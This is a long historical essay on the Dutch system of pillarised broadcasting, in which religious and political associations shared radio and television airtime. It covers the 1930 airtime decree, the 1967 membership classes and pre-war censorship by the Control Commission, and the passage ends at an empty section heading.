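# Dutch pillarised broadcasting: dividing airtime among social associations as a safeguard against control by one actor

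## What were the Dutch pillars, and how did they come to run radio?

Pillarised broadcasting is the Dutch system in which religious and political associations, rather than one national corporation, make the programmes on public radio and later television. It took shape between 1924 and 1930. By 1930 Catholics, orthodox Protestants, socialists and liberals each had a large broadcaster, liberal Protestants had a small one, and all five broadcasters shared two transmitters. In the same years, Britain gave all radio broadcasting to the BBC.

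Pillarised broadcasting takes its name from the pillars (*zuilen*), religious or political communities that each had their own schools, unions, newspapers and party. Pillarisation, the organisation of Dutch social life along these lines, was strongest from about 1920 to 1960. In *Der katholische Rundfunk im niederländischen Rundfunksystem von 1925 bis 1975*, Hemels finds it in the press, professional bodies, health care, sports clubs, social work, youth movements and every level of education. The employers' association AWVN, in its *Geheugen van de polder* (2019), describes Catholics, Protestants, liberals and socialists as each creating a society of their own.

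Around 1930, a hypothetical Amsterdam metalworker who voted for the Social Democratic Workers' Party (SDAP) could join the metalworkers' union, his wife a social-democratic women's club and their children the Workers' Youth Central. The family could read the newspaper *Het Volk* and take adult education from the Institute for Workers' Development. In the evening they could listen to the socialist broadcaster VARA, which aired talks by the same union and women's clubs, and by the Vegetarians' League. These organisations existed, and Bas de Jong describes most of them in WBS's *De VARA* (2017). He writes that listeners didn't much like the talks, so VARA lightened them with music by like-minded players, including a mandolin orchestra called PALVU, an abbreviation of the Dutch for "Workers of the world, unite!". Satire, the radio serial and dance tunes were more popular. In 1930 VARA had 67,674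 paying members, more than the SDAP.

Scholars disagree about why Dutch society divided in this way. Piët, in *Het Nederlands radio- en televisiebestel*, traces the division to the nineteenth century, when Catholics, orthodox Protestants and socialists each banded together to free themselves from what they felt was oppression. Sengers (2019), in *'Begin met moed onder Gods zegen'*, lists emancipation as one of four standard explanations, alongside protecting religious minorities, mobilising people in a modernising society, and pacifying conflicts between minorities. Melching's political account, in *De omroepkwestie*, is probably the most useful for understanding radio. When radio arrived, Catholics and orthodox Protestants already knew that they could outmanoeuvre the liberal elite by working together, and occasionally with the socialists. Doing so had won them equal standing for denominational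 schools in 1917, in a settlement that also brought universal male suffrage.

The Dutch system is a clear case of external pluralism, which creates variety by giving different groups separate broadcasters, each free to be as one-sided as it likes. Under internal pluralism, a single broadcaster must represent the different groups itself. A country can mix the two, as Belgium did in 1930. *Radiostrijd tussen de twee wereldoorlogen* (Putseys, 1986) explains that Belgium's new national institute had to be strictly impartial in its own work, while partisan associations got airtime on it.

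### A factory with a transmitter

Dutch radio began as a way to sell receivers. On 5 November 1919, the engineer Hanso Schotanus à Steringa Idzerda advertised a broadcast in a newspaper, and at eight the next evening he transmitted it from his home in The Hague. *A Short History of the Dutch Broadcasting Policy* (2021) says he may have been the first person in the world to broadcast on a fixed schedule, though Hemels is more cautious about claims of firsts. Idzerda promoted his own brand of receiver and, because his signal carried across the North Sea, had a sponsorship deal with the *Daily Mail* in London. He also asked listeners for money, but his income was too low and he went bankrupt in the mid-1920s.

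His successor, the Nederlandsche Seintoestellen Fabriek (NSF), lasted longer. The NSF, a Hilversum maker of maritime wireless equipment and a subsidiary of the electronics company Philips, started test broadcasts in July 1923. It too wanted to sell sets and parts, as *Oprichting VARA volgt na NCRV* notes. A committee of factory staff, the Hilversumsche Draadlooze Omroep (HDO), made the programmes. It was led by the head of sales, Willem Vogt, a former telegraphist in the Dutch East Indies. The factory let the HDO use the transmitter free of charge, and both expected the government to build a national broadcaster on this start, according to *Het Nederlandse omroepwezen in hoofdtrekken geschetst*.

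The government did not intervene, and other groups began asking the factory for airtime. Sonneveld House's *Religious denominations in a cabinet* records that the orthodox Protestants paid 3,000 guilders a year for one evening a week. The Catholics took Tuesdays and the socialists Saturdays. According to Melching, the HDO's monopoly had lasted little more than a year. External pluralism thus began as rental contracts, some years before any law provided for it.

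### What each group wanted

| Broadcaster | Community | Founding | Members in 1930 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCRV (Dutch Christian Radio Association) | Orthodox Protestant | 15 November 1924 | 70,000 |
| KRO (Catholic Radio Broadcaster) | Catholic | 1925; a foundation from 1926 | 80,000 |
| VARA (Association of Workers' Radio Amateurs) | Socialist | 1 November 1925 | 70,000 |
| VPRO (Liberal Protestant Radio Broadcaster) | Liberal Protestant | 15 July 1926 | 9,000 |
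| AVRO (General Radio Broadcasting Association) | General, in practice liberal | 1 January 1928, out of the HDO | 180,000 |

The membership figures are rounded and come from Hemels, who counts the KRO's paying supporters as members, although a foundation legally has none. Some of the dates are less certain than they look, since Piët dates the NCRV to June 1924 and the VPRO to May 1926.

Pieter Kors Domisse, a 25-year-old radio amateur from Maassluis, initiated the NCRV, which wanted airtime for religious programmes. The Catholics followed within months, partly because they saw other churches already on the air. Their leading figure was Lambertus Perquin, a Dominican priest in Amsterdam who had once worked as a censor for a Catholic newspaper. He saw radio as a powerful way to make the Catholic outlook known. Hemels writes that he also wanted it to defend Catholics against the ideas of people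 who thought differently and the "neutral" view of life, since either might confuse them. The HDO transmitted the first Catholic broadcast, a High Mass from Perquin's parish church, on 4 October 1925.

VARA was partly a reaction to all this. L.J. van Looi, a reporter for *Het Volk*, saw the churches organising and wanted to guarantee the socialists a voice as well. His party was lukewarm. Its secretary, Cornelis Werkhoven, argued on several government commissions for a national broadcaster run as a state enterprise, which would put the general interest above the "fragmentary" interest of VARA or even of the labour movement.

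Unlike the other associations, the VPRO objected to division in principle. Liberal Protestants did not claim a separate culture, as Kooyman (1972) explains, so they saw no reason for a separate broadcaster with a full range of programmes. They wanted a national broadcaster that would foster tolerance and leave them some room for religious programmes. But they refused to accept Vogt's organisation as that broadcaster, so they set up their own association and kept it small. It came too late to rent even one evening of airtime. *Eigen omroep vrijzinnig protestanten* reports that the country's only transmitter was already full all week, and that the VPRO had to rely on the goodwill of the other associations.

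AVRO grew out of the HDO through a merger of two competing general broadcasters, ANRO and NOV. It said it aimed to promote radio without favouring any religious or political outlook, and to leave out anything that might hurt people with other views. It considered the other broadcasters unnecessary, according to *AVRO komt tot stand na fusie ANRO en NOV*.

### Why the national plans failed

The HDO, Philips, the VPRO and the leadership of the SDAP all wanted a single national broadcaster. For a long time, VARA was willing to settle for a few hours of airtime within a national framework. The firm opponents were the NCRV and the KRO.

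In 1925 the government installed its second commission on the question, under the Catholic former prime minister Charles Ruijs de Beerenbrouck. *Radio en Algemeen Nederlandsch Verbond* welcomed it and expressed the hope that radio would strengthen the national spirit. The commission's report disappointed people who shared that hope, and a private body, the General Dutch League (Algemeen Nederlandsch Verbond), then set up its own commission of Catholics, orthodox Protestants and liberal Protestants, which started work in December 1926. By May 1927 its members had agreed unanimously on a plan for one national broadcaster in which the different outlooks would all have a place, an arrangement known as internal pluralism. The League's magazine, Neerlandia, reported that press coverage was mostly favourable.

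So people from the different camps could agree on a design, but they could not commit their own organisations to it. *Nationale omroep*, a plea that the magazine printed in 1927, complains that many believers of the same faiths as the commission's members disliked the result and held on to their independent broadcasters. It also points out an inconsistency in the positions of the NCRV and the KRO. The two had asked for all four population groups to jointly manage a proposed short-wave service to the Dutch East Indies, arguing that only a joint body could make a truly national programme. The article asks why that should hold for the colonies and not at home. A likely reason is that the two broadcasters were about to get a transmitter at home.

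### The transmitter at Huizen

The history of that transmitter, which Melching reconstructed from the Philips archives, explains much of the failure. In January 1926 NSF's director, Antoine Dubois, faced a demand that he stop renting out the Hilversum transmitter. He couldn't, because he had contracts with three associations. The HDO then proposed a second transmitter, on which it would have first claim. Anton Philips, the head of the company, agreed. He thought that good programmes would sell receivers, and that making them meant keeping the HDO apart from the "sectarians". In April he told Dubois to adjust the cost estimates if necessary.

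The NCRV and the KRO had meanwhile applied together for a licence to use the second wavelength. A minister from the orthodox Protestant Anti-Revolutionary Party granted it on 11 September 1926. He cited the non-neutral broadcasters' rapid growth, their origins in the population groups themselves, and the fact that they sought no profit.

The two sides were now at a stalemate, because the Christian broadcasters had a licence but no transmitter, and the HDO lacked the political support to become the national broadcaster despite having plenty of airtime. Philips mainly wanted legislation soon so that the market could settle. In October Dubois attended the NCRV's general meeting and reported to head office that membership was rising fast and included four sitting cabinet ministers, and within weeks the company had changed sides.

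By December the outline of a secret deal was in place. The NCRV and the KRO would own half of a new company and Philips the other half. The broadcasters put in hardly any cash. They paid for their shares with the licence, and Philips lent them a complete transmitter. The project was estimated to cost about 100,000 guilders. The station at Huizen went into use on 22 October 1927, with airtime split equally between the two broadcasters. The KRO and the NCRV relied largely on credit to build the station, though they are usually described as its builders. As far as Melching could establish, they repaid only a limited part of the debt.

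He considers the company's support decisive. That may overstate it a little, since the licence came before Philips switched and the cabinet's sympathies were clear by then. The NCRV's chairman also told Dubois that Telefunken and other firms had made attractive offers. Perhaps Philips mostly made the outcome quicker and cheaper. But once the two broadcasters had a station, it was much harder to take radio away from them. When parliament revised the telegraph and telephone law in 1928, an Anti-Revolutionary member secured an amendment obliging the minister to divide airtime "fairly". With Huizen on the air, that fairly clearly meant giving the separate broadcasters a share. VARA came to accept the divided system, because a full share as a separate broadcaster now looked better than a few hours inside a national one.

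In these negotiations, Philips wanted sales, the churches wanted to reach and protect their own people, and the socialists did not want to be left behind. Nobody was guarding against a dictator. Ruijs de Beerenbrouck warned that radio enters the family circle and can do great harm before anyone can prevent it. The remedies that came to mind in his camp, Melching writes, were confessional broadcasters and strong censorship, so the camp was hardly trying to keep the state out of broadcasting.

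A shortage of frequencies turned the rivalry into a system of fixed shares. International agreements left the Netherlands two transmitters, so more time for one group meant less for another, and each had reason to secure its share before the law fixed the division. But scarcity alone doesn't explain the result, since *Nationale omroep* argued for unity on the grounds that the country might soon have to make do with a single station.

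### The broadcaster for everyone

AVRO lost the most from the outcome. It was the largest of the five and tried to present itself as a national broadcaster, even transmitting morning devotions and liturgies. *Willem Vogt, de AVRO en de Duitse bezetting*, a 2025 historical investigation by Wijfjes, gives two reasons why this was unconvincing. AVRO's ties to the powerful newspaper group around *De Telegraaf* made people doubt its independence, and its constant attacks on the division of radio along party-political lines made it a participant in the dispute. Vogt's reputation didn't help either. He faced accusations of fraud and corruption until 1931, when a panel led by a law professor cleared him of both but criticised two lesser acts.

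Even if AVRO had behaved better, its claim to be neutral could not have persuaded the people it most needed to persuade. Perquin believed that a Catholic broadcaster existed partly to resist the "neutral" view of life. To him, a broadcaster that treated all religions alike was already taking a liberal position. In Hemels's account, AVRO ended up playing the role of a fifth pillar, more or less against its will.

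In May 1930 the minister's airtime decree gave AVRO the same share as the KRO, the NCRV and VARA. On 6 September more than 130,000 people protested on the Houtrust grounds in The Hague, in one of the largest demonstrations in Dutch history, but the decree remained in force.

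## How were airtime, transmitters and money divided?

The airtime decree of 1930 gave AVRO, the KRO, the NCRV and VARA equal shares of the hours on the country's two transmitters, although AVRO had more than twice as many members as any of the others. Equal shares lasted until the mid-1960s. A 1967 law then sorted the associations into three classes by membership and gave the larger ones more time. Between the decree and this law, the state had acquired most of the transmitter company and begun to pay for programmes, so the associations came to depend less on their members' money and more on how many members they had.

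### From a telegraph law to the airtime decree

The radio law of 1928 was an amendment to the Telegraph and Telephone Act of 1904. Hemels notes that every Dutch rule on broadcasting rested on that act until 1969. The 1928 law required a fair division but did not define fairness, and parliament left the details to a later order.

Until the order came, the associations mostly kept what they had. Parliament had provisionally approved the existing arrangement in November 1927, according to *Zendtijdverdeling radio gehandhaafd*, a chronicle entry in DBNL, the digital library of Dutch literature. ANRO, soon to become AVRO, had the Hilversum transmitter but had to leave a little time for VARA and the VPRO. The KRO and the NCRV had the Huizen transmitter but had to let the VPRO on once a week. The Ruijs de Beerenbrouck commission had proposed a general broadcaster in which the associations would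 hold shares in proportion to their following, but the minister did not adopt this. AVRO would have done much better under that proposal than under the formula adopted.

Two sets of rules followed in May 1930. The Radio Regulations set the conditions for a licence. According to Dera's *‘’k Heb nog lang geen vijanden genoeg!’*, the new rules required broadcasters to provide entertaining, instructive, political, aesthetic, ethical and religious programmes, so the large associations had to offer more than sermons or speeches. The airtime decree then settled who got which hours.

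Paul Reymer, the Catholic minister of public works, published the airtime decree on 15 May. The four large associations each got 20% of the airtime, a joint "general programme" got 15%, and small broadcasters got 5%. According to DBNL's *Reymer publiceert fel omstreden Zendtijdbesluit*, the general programme had Mondays at Hilversum and Fridays at Huizen. One day in seven on each station is about 14% of the total, consistent with its 15% share.

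Other accounts give the large associations more. In Hemels's account, the small broadcasters got 5% and each of the four large associations got a quarter of the rest. WBS also puts VARA's share at a quarter, or fifty hours a week. These accounts probably describe the same division, since a quarter of 95% is 23.75%, which equals 20% plus a quarter of the 15% that the four had to fill together. If VARA's fifty hours include its part of the general programme, the two stations were each on the air for about fifteen hours a day, which sounds plausible.

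Government files support the version with a separate joint programme. Winkelman (1988), in *Inventaris van het archief van het Hoofdbestuur der Posterijen, Telegrafie en Telefonie*, lists many of them by the point of the decree they concern. Point 3 dealt with the days of the general programme and point 7 with the time for small broadcasters. So 20% is the better figure for what an association could fill as it liked. The difference matters a little less because, according to Melching, the joint programme hardly worked in practice.

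The VPRO received most of the 5% for small broadcasters, including Friday evenings at Hilversum. The rest went to tiny licence holders, among them the freethinkers, the police and a fund for educating seafarers. The decree also covered airtime on royal occasions and the labour movement's days of celebration. Associations could swap hours if the minister agreed. The VPRO and AVRO did so in the 1930s around the Kurhaus concerts, and the correspondence about it dates from 1932 to 1936.

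### AVRO's protest

Reymer put AVRO and VARA together on the Hilversum transmitter and left the KRO and the NCRV at Huizen. AVRO had been using most of the Hilversum airtime, so VARA's new hours came largely from AVRO, which lost half its airtime. According to DBNL's *AVRO houdt massameeting tegen zendtijdbesluit*, AVRO was particularly stung by losing it to its great socialist rival.

AVRO had a case for more airtime based on its membership. In 1930 the five broadcasters had about 409,000 members between them, of whom 180,000 (44%) belonged to AVRO. Dividing airtime by membership would have left AVRO with roughly the same share as before the decree. Instead, VARA got about two and a half times as much airtime per member as AVRO.

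AVRO's supporters had expected this, and in May 1929 they gave Reymer's predecessor a petition with 400,000 signatures asking for a transmitter that AVRO would not have to share. After the decree came out anyway and the lower house approved it, a support group called De Vrije Luistervink (roughly, "the free eavesdropper") petitioned Queen Wilhelmina. *‘Godsdienstlasteraars’ uit de ether geweerd*, on offshoreradio.info, reproduces the group's complaint that the state had expropriated half of the general broadcaster's time to benefit party politics that splintered the nation. An AVRO clergyman named Ekering reportedly tore up a portrait of the minister.

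The demonstration on the Houtrust grounds followed on 6 September. *The Nation is Divided into Parties* estimates the crowd at 140,000. A picture caption in the DBNL chronicle gives 300,000, which looks like an exaggeration. The organisers had called for only 50,000, according to the National Library of New Zealand's *Dutch Radio Upheaval*, a magazine report from November 1930. Speakers argued that radio was the only place left where people could feel free outside their political or religious compartment, and accused the politicians of "trade IN religion".

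The New Zealand magazine also put the petition to the queen at 460,000 signatures. Its report clearly sides with AVRO and gets some basic facts wrong, such as counting three religious associations among the winners when VARA was socialist. But even a somewhat smaller petition would have been remarkable. Dera puts the number of radio listeners at about 140,000 in January 1930 and 430,000 a year later. These figures must be counts of registered sets or something similar, since AVRO alone had 180,000 members and several people could listen to one set.

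The General Dutch League offered a third idea of fairness. *De verdeeling van den radiozendtijd in Nederland*, published in the League's magazine Neerlandia, proposed keeping one station entirely for general programmes, meaning good music, education and entertainment that everyone could follow without taking offence. All the associations with a religious or political message would share the other station. The writer considered this fair because the public would generally see it as fair, but admitted that the associations would disagree. They had reason to, because the Catholics and the orthodox Protestants disputed that radio could be neutral at all.

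Reymer therefore had at least three rules to choose from: equal shares for each large association, shares by membership, or half the air for general programmes. He chose equal shares, the rule that best prevented any single association from dominating. AVRO could not win back its hours by recruiting, and a smaller association did not lose hours when its rivals grew. But listeners had no influence on the division. Melching writes that it stayed the same from 1930 until the 1960s whatever the audience figures were, and that new organisations could not obtain the same status.

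VARA suddenly had to fill all that time. Its quarrels with AVRO had earned it the nickname "Van Armoede Rammelt Alles" ("everything rattles from poverty"), a play on its initials. According to Dera, it hired people very quickly. One of them was the best-selling novelist A.M. de Jong, who got a weekly half-hour on books. Some board members objected that he wasn't a radio man, and the secretary thought he lacked a voice for the microphone, but he got the job because he was famous.

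### One company for the transmitters

In the early 1930s the associations still depended on private equipment. AVRO and VARA rented the Hilversum transmitter from the NSF, and the KRO and the NCRV shared Huizen with Philips. The arrangement led to disputes. Winkelman's inventory lists one between VARA and the NSF in 1931 over a clause in a new contract, and another between the NSF and the associations in 1933 over the rent of a new installation.

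A law of 22 July 1935 ended private ownership of the transmitters and created Nozema, a company that would build, manage and operate them all. The state postal service, the PTT, held 60% of the shares, and AVRO, the KRO, the NCRV and VARA held 10% each. The VPRO had none. Antoine Dubois of the NSF became Nozema's director. The Huizen mast was demolished with explosives in 1936, and Nozema built a new station at Lopik.

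The associations no longer had to bargain with a manufacturer, and the four large ones held equal stakes in the company. But the KRO and the NCRV also gave up the asset that had done most to win them their position. Dutch radio now had five independent programme makers and one technical company. The state held the majority in that company through the PTT, which the four associations together could not outvote on shareholding alone. Anyone who controlled the state would therefore also control the transmitters, however the decree had divided the hours.

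### Members, guides and fees

Before 1940, the associations were funded entirely by contributions from members and supporters and by sales of their programme guides, according to Hemels. These weekly magazines contained the schedule and articles about the programmes. The Catholic guide began in May 1925, months before the first Catholic broadcast, and at first contained mostly technical information for radio amateurs. By 1930, AVRO's guide, *De Radiobode*, had a circulation of 230,000, well above the association's membership.

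An association's popularity therefore affected its income but not its airtime. AVRO and VARA had the same number of hours, but AVRO had more than twice as many members to help pay for its programmes. A minister could take away an association's hours, and a new Control Commission checked the programmes, but the associations received no government subsidy that a minister could cut.

Plans for a compulsory fee on listeners went back to 1927 (offshoreradio.info, 2023). The government had prepared one before the war, but listeners first had to pay it under the German occupation. The fee remained after the liberation, and the government became partly responsible for broadcasting finance. The PTT collected the fee. Later, AVRO's Willem Vogt and KRO director P.A.M. Speet travelled to Cologne and then Zürich to study how others collected it, because a new radio law might transfer the job to Nozema.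 The government, which had already promised that law, promised it again.

Television was too expensive for contributions to cover. The government took over the cost of television programmes in 1954 and introduced a television fee the following year. Advertising began on television on 2 January 1967 and on radio on 1 March 1968. Only a separate foundation, the STER, could broadcast commercials, so an association could not enrich itself by selling its own.

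By the end of the 1960s, public money covered most of the costs that members had once paid. The broadcasting bill sent to the Senate, Eerste Kamer's *Nader gewijzigd ontwerp van wet tot regeling van de omroep (Omroepwet)*, required the minister to reimburse the associations for all direct broadcasting expenses that he had approved. In return, they had to submit budgets and accounts to him. They still had to charge members a fee, but the minimum was only five guilders a year, rising to ten in 1974.

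The guides became more important in the same period because they were now the main way to gather members. The law made this possible in two steps.

First, it protected the listings. NOS, the joint body of the associations, collected everyone's programme details and could release them in full for publication only to the associations. Anyone else who copied the listings without its permission infringed copyright, unless they could prove the information came from elsewhere. A household that wanted the complete weekly schedule therefore more or less had to buy it from one of the associations.

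Second, a subscriber who paid at least thirteen guilders a year, the minimum price for membership with a guide, became a member unless he or she expressly declined. The KRO could therefore count a household that took the Catholic guide because it liked the layout, and never answered the question about membership, in the same way as a devout family that had supported it since 1926. The law required every member to hold a radio or television licence, which excluded invented names and people without a set, but did not exclude subscribers who only wanted the guide.

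In 1967, AVRO merged with a foundation that had no right to broadcast but owned a widely read magazine, *Televizier*. AVRO's membership grew from 385,000 in 1965 to 807,000 in 1970. Hemels calls this the most spectacular growth of any broadcaster and attributes it more to the merger than to successful recruiting.

### The law of 1967

The law tied airtime to membership and opened the system to newcomers for the first time, after a political struggle that had brought down a cabinet. It dates from 1 March 1967 and came into force on 29 May 1969, though temporary rules had applied some of its principles since December 1965.

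Besides having members, an applicant had to exist mainly for broadcasting, make a full range of programmes, put any profit back into them, and meet cultural, religious or spiritual needs felt among the population. If it qualified, its place depended on the following thresholds.

| Status | Members | Airtime |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | 400,000 or more | 5 parts |
| Class B | 250,000 to 399,999 | 3 parts |
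| Class C | 100,000 to 249,999 | 1 part, and at least 2½ hours a week |
| Aspirant | At least 15,000; at least 40,000 from 1974 | 3 hours of radio, 1 hour of television or both each week |

An aspirant had two years to reach 100,000 members. An association that fell below a threshold had a year to recover before it lost any airtime. The entertainment broadcaster TROS started as an aspirant in October 1966 and entered class C a year later, class B in 1971 and class A in 1974.

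The parts applied only to the time left after the minister had set some aside for others. NOS received at least 15% of radio time and 25% of television time, and at most 40% of either. Its programmes had to bring together the different currents in society, including those without a broadcaster of their own. Churches, humanists, political parties and small institutions could together receive up to 10%, and a few minutes a day went to advertising. NOS was thus a much more substantial version of the general programme of 1930. In January 1975 it filled about 77 of some 404 radio hours a week, or 19%, and had its own staff to make programmes.

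The old principle of equality survived on the NOS board, where each association appointed the same number of members whatever its size. Together the associations appointed half the board, while cultural and social organisations appointed a quarter and the Crown a quarter. The associations could block a proposal if they all agreed, but they needed support from other members to pass one.

If five class A and two class C broadcasters, the mix at the beginning of 1975, divided a hypothetical 81 hours, each class A broadcaster would get five parts and each class C broadcaster one. That makes 27 parts of 3 hours, so each class A broadcaster would get 15 hours and each class C broadcaster 3. The membership figures below are the real ones for 1975, from Hemels.

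| Broadcaster | Class | Members in 1975 | Hours in the illustration | Hours per 100,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVRO | A | 827,000 | 15 | 1.8 |
| TROS | A | 600,000 | 15 | 2.5 |
| KRO | A | 542,000 | 15 | 2.8 |
| VARA | A | 493,000 | 15 | 3.0 |
| NCRV | A | 488,000 | 15 | 3.1 |
| VPRO | C | 144,000 | 3 | 2.1 |
| EO (evangelical) | C | 141,000 | 3 | 2.1 |

An association's parts increased only when its membership reached a threshold. Growing from 249,999 to 250,000 members tripled them. Members beyond 400,000 added nothing, which is why AVRO again came out worst. The NCRV could have lost 88,000 members and kept the same airtime.

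The membership classes also favoured two medium-sized associations over one large one. If AVRO had split into two associations of 413,500 members and both had qualified for class A, the airtime in the illustration would be divided into 32 parts. The two halves would together have about 25 hours instead of 15, and every other class A broadcaster would drop to under 13. Limiting the largest association's share arguably suited a system meant to prevent domination, but the classes also gave associations a strong incentive to collect 400,000 names as cheaply as possible.

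In 1972 a commission under J. Nagel of the Labour Party proposed replacing the membership count with broadcasting elections every four years. An association would be in class A with more than 12% of the vote, class B with 8 to 12% and class C with 4 to 8%. In a trial poll in 1974, TROS won 25.3% of the vote with 15.8% of all members. AVRO had 26.9% of the members but won only 14.8% of the vote, as might be expected if many of them had simply wanted a magazine. The VPRO, with 4.5% of members, won 11.2% and would have moved up to class B, while the EO won 3.3% and would have lost its place. The poll is weak evidence of how people would really vote, because nothing was at stake, but the gaps are large enough to suggest that membership was a poor measure of support. Minister Van Doorn, a former chairman of the KRO, rejected elections, and Hemels agreed with him.

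Hemels wrote in 1975 that the ratio had for some years been impossible to apply. The number of broadcasters had grown, several had moved up a class, and airtime had not kept pace with demand.

His list of weekly hours for 1 January 1975 shows an exception to the ratio on radio. Four of the class A broadcasters had 55 hours and 30 minutes and the two in class C had 11 hours and 6 minutes, exactly five to one, but AVRO had 66 hours and 36 minutes. After passing 800,000 members, AVRO had claimed to be a "super-broadcaster", a status that the law did not mention, and from October 1972 it received extra radio time but no extra television time. This may have been legal, because the law let the minister set the ratio aside where it would produce a disproportionate division.

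Television time was harder to divide because there was much less of it. Class A broadcasters had 8 hours and 20 minutes a week. A fifth of that, 1 hour and 40 minutes, would have been below the legal minimum, so the VPRO and the EO had 2½ hours each, and the ratio was about 3.3 to one instead of five to one. This gave the EO slightly more television time per member than the NCRV, and both had about 1.7 times as much as AVRO.

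## Did the division keep the government from controlling what was said?

The division of airtime did not keep the government from controlling what was said. From August 1930 a state body, the Control Commission, checked radio programmes before they went on the air and could remove a single line or a whole programme. The airtime decree gave VARA as many hours as the Catholics had, but it didn't protect what VARA broadcast during those hours. Over the next ten years VARA accounted for almost three quarters of the programmes that the commission refused in whole or in part. The government also took VARA off the air for a day in 1934, and in 1936 it decided to withdraw the licence of a small freethinkers' broadcaster.

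### Before the commission

The state corrected broadcasters from the start. It first reprimanded Idzerda in January 1920, about two months after his first advertised broadcast. Once the associations existed, the main worry was politics, especially socialist politics. In 1927 opponents accused VARA of using radio for propaganda and of calling for strikes and revolt. Hendrik van der Vegte, the Anti-Revolutionary minister of public works, wrote to VARA that he did not want to infringe its freedom of speech but expected a large measure of "self-restraint", so that it would not hurt people who thought differently. *De preutschheidszedemeesters* (de Kock 2018), a study of how the Dutch parliament reacted to new media between the wars, reports the letter.

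In the 1929 election campaign, the government did not at first get the division of airtime it wanted. VARA wanted to give eighteen SDAP candidates fifteen to twenty minutes each, and asked AVRO for sixteen evenings. AVRO then asked the new Radio Council (Radioraad), which advised the government, for a complete ban on political broadcasts until the vote. The council refused and opened up hours when the transmitters were normally silent. Small parties with no regular airtime could also apply for these hours. The government wanted the extra time divided in favour of the coalition parties, but the council drew lots for each quarter-hour.

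This worked until 2 July, the day before the election. VARA had obtained all of AVRO's airtime for that day in exchange for 1,000 guilders and its own hours on Queen Wilhelmina's birthday. It planned to broadcast a political radio play and a speech by Willem Vliegen, one of the founders of Dutch social democracy, that evening, outside the hours set aside for politics. The religious parties complained, and Van der Vegte forbade Vliegen to talk about politics. The Communist Party and another revolutionary party did get permission to broadcast, on condition that an intelligence officer attended all their meetings about it. De Kock describes all this as steering and control, and thinks the word "censorship" goes too far. That seems too lenient, because a minister restricted what an opponent could say the day before an election.

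Officials had no legal power at this point to enforce their objections to a programme. This worried the government mainly because of its relations with other countries. Every large association had given it reason to worry. A speaker on VARA had supported a strike in England, one on the KRO had attacked the Mexican president, the NCRV opposed the Soviet Union, and someone on AVRO had spoken favourably about annexing Flanders.

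The turning point was the first broadcast of the freethinkers' VRO (Vrijdenkers Radio Omroep) on 29 September 1929. Most of its members came from De Dageraad, a society that fought all religious dogma. The VRO had no hours of its own, so it rented some of AVRO's through VARA. It used them for a critical discussion of a speech by Benito Mussolini, whose government was on friendly terms with the Dutch one. The speakers attacked Mussolini personally, and also the Pope. Halfway through, a PTT official cut off the broadcast, leaving 45 minutes of silence. According to *Zendmachtiging VRO ingetrokken*, the stated reason was that the remarks about Mussolini had endangered the security of the state. The responsible minister was now Paul Reymer, who would sign the airtime decree eight months later.

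A single official could end that talk, even though three associations had helped to put it on the air. Freethinkers and socialists held a protest meeting in The Hague a week later, but the government decided it needed more control.

### The Control Commission

Article 7 of the constitution limited government control by stating that nobody needed prior permission to publish thoughts or feelings through the printing press. Most jurists read the article literally and did not think it covered radio. George van den Bergh, a jurist and SDAP senator, thought it should, because he expected that spoken media might one day replace the press entirely, and a freedom limited to print would then disappear with it.

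Reymer defended the difference in the lower house on 23 October 1930. He argued that people choose to buy a newspaper or a cinema ticket, and he repeated Ruijs de Beerenbrouck's warning about radio in the family circle. Willem Albarda of the SDAP answered that people had also predicted endless disasters from a free press, and that almost none had happened. He thought freedom of speech included the freedom to correct bad speech. But the socialists did not fully agree among themselves. Another SDAP member, Asser Kleerekoper, had told the same house in 1929 that some government supervision of a public organ of opinion was "unavoidable".

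The commission, called the Radio-Omroep-Controle-Commissie or "Rococo" for short, was already at work by the time of the debate. Its task was to keep off the air anything that endangered the security of the state, public order or good morals. It operated under a regulation of 3 July 1930, started on 16 July and began its advance checks in August, according to Sugiura's *オランダにおけるラジオの普及と放送の検閲* (2007), a Japanese study of the censorship.

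The commission's membership was one-sided. De Kock counts four prominent politicians from the Anti-Revolutionary Party, the Christian Historical Union (CHU) and the Roman Catholic State Party (RKSP), plus two jurists without a party. Sugiura counts five members, and the sixth person was probably the secretary. J.Th. de Visser, a former education minister from the CHU, chaired the commission. The SDAP, the second-largest party in the lower house, had no members on it. When a nervous VARA raised this, Reymer replied that the commission did not need to represent every pillar because it would judge the broadcasts objectively.

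The state and the associations partly overlapped. The parties in the commission belonged to the same communities as the KRO and the NCRV, so in practice people from two pillars checked the programmes of every pillar.

Associations sent in the details of planned programmes for checking. If the details raised doubts, the commission asked for a fuller account of the content, then approved the programme, required changes or refused it. If the commission's members could not agree, the minister decided. Officials also listened to the broadcast and could switch it off on their own authority. An association got a warning for a careless phrase. It could lose airtime if it broadcast something without approval or departed from what the commission had approved.

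The rules went a long way beyond state security. Sugiura's list includes:

- propaganda for a party, and attacks on other parties or organisations
- advertisements for books, so that big publishers could not buy their way to high sales
- slang, once the commission had worked out which words it objected to
- almost anything about sex, with even serious discussion of courtship and marriage confined to late at night

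The commission soon used these powers. On 13 September 1930, a week after AVRO's demonstration in The Hague, a VARA broadcast went off the air partway through, an incident the cartoonist Hahn (1930) drew in *Olie op het vuur* ("Oil on the fire"). In 1931 the censors banned a VARA programme about the 1924 murder of the Italian socialist politician Giacomo Matteotti by fascists. The subject was Mussolini's Italy, as it had been with the VRO two years earlier.

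Sugiura's figures come from the tables in Huub Wijfjes's *Radio onder restrictie* (1988), the main study of Dutch radio censorship before the war. According to these figures, VARA received 73% of all refusals between 1930 and 1940, and more than 80% between 1933 and 1935. De Kock writes that over 80% of interventions were against VARA without limiting this to particular years, but this looks like the figure for the worst period. VARA filled a little under a quarter of the airtime, so from 1930 to 1940 it had roughly nine times as many refusals per hour as the rest of Dutch radio.

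That doesn't prove bias by itself, because VARA probably broadcast more political material than the others. De Kock's comparison with the NCRV is stronger evidence, since the NCRV regularly attacked the communists and the commission did not treat this as a problem. The KRO had the second-highest number of refusals, far behind VARA. Most were for repeatedly advertising Catholic organisations, and the KRO usually lost a passage rather than the whole programme. Public order was the ground for 43% of all interventions, well ahead of state security and good morals.

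De Kock traces the suspicion of VARA to 1918, when the SDAP leader Pieter Jelles Troelstra called on parliament to hand over power. The party became steadily more committed to parliamentary government afterwards, but its opponents never fully trusted that commitment.

### After the mutiny

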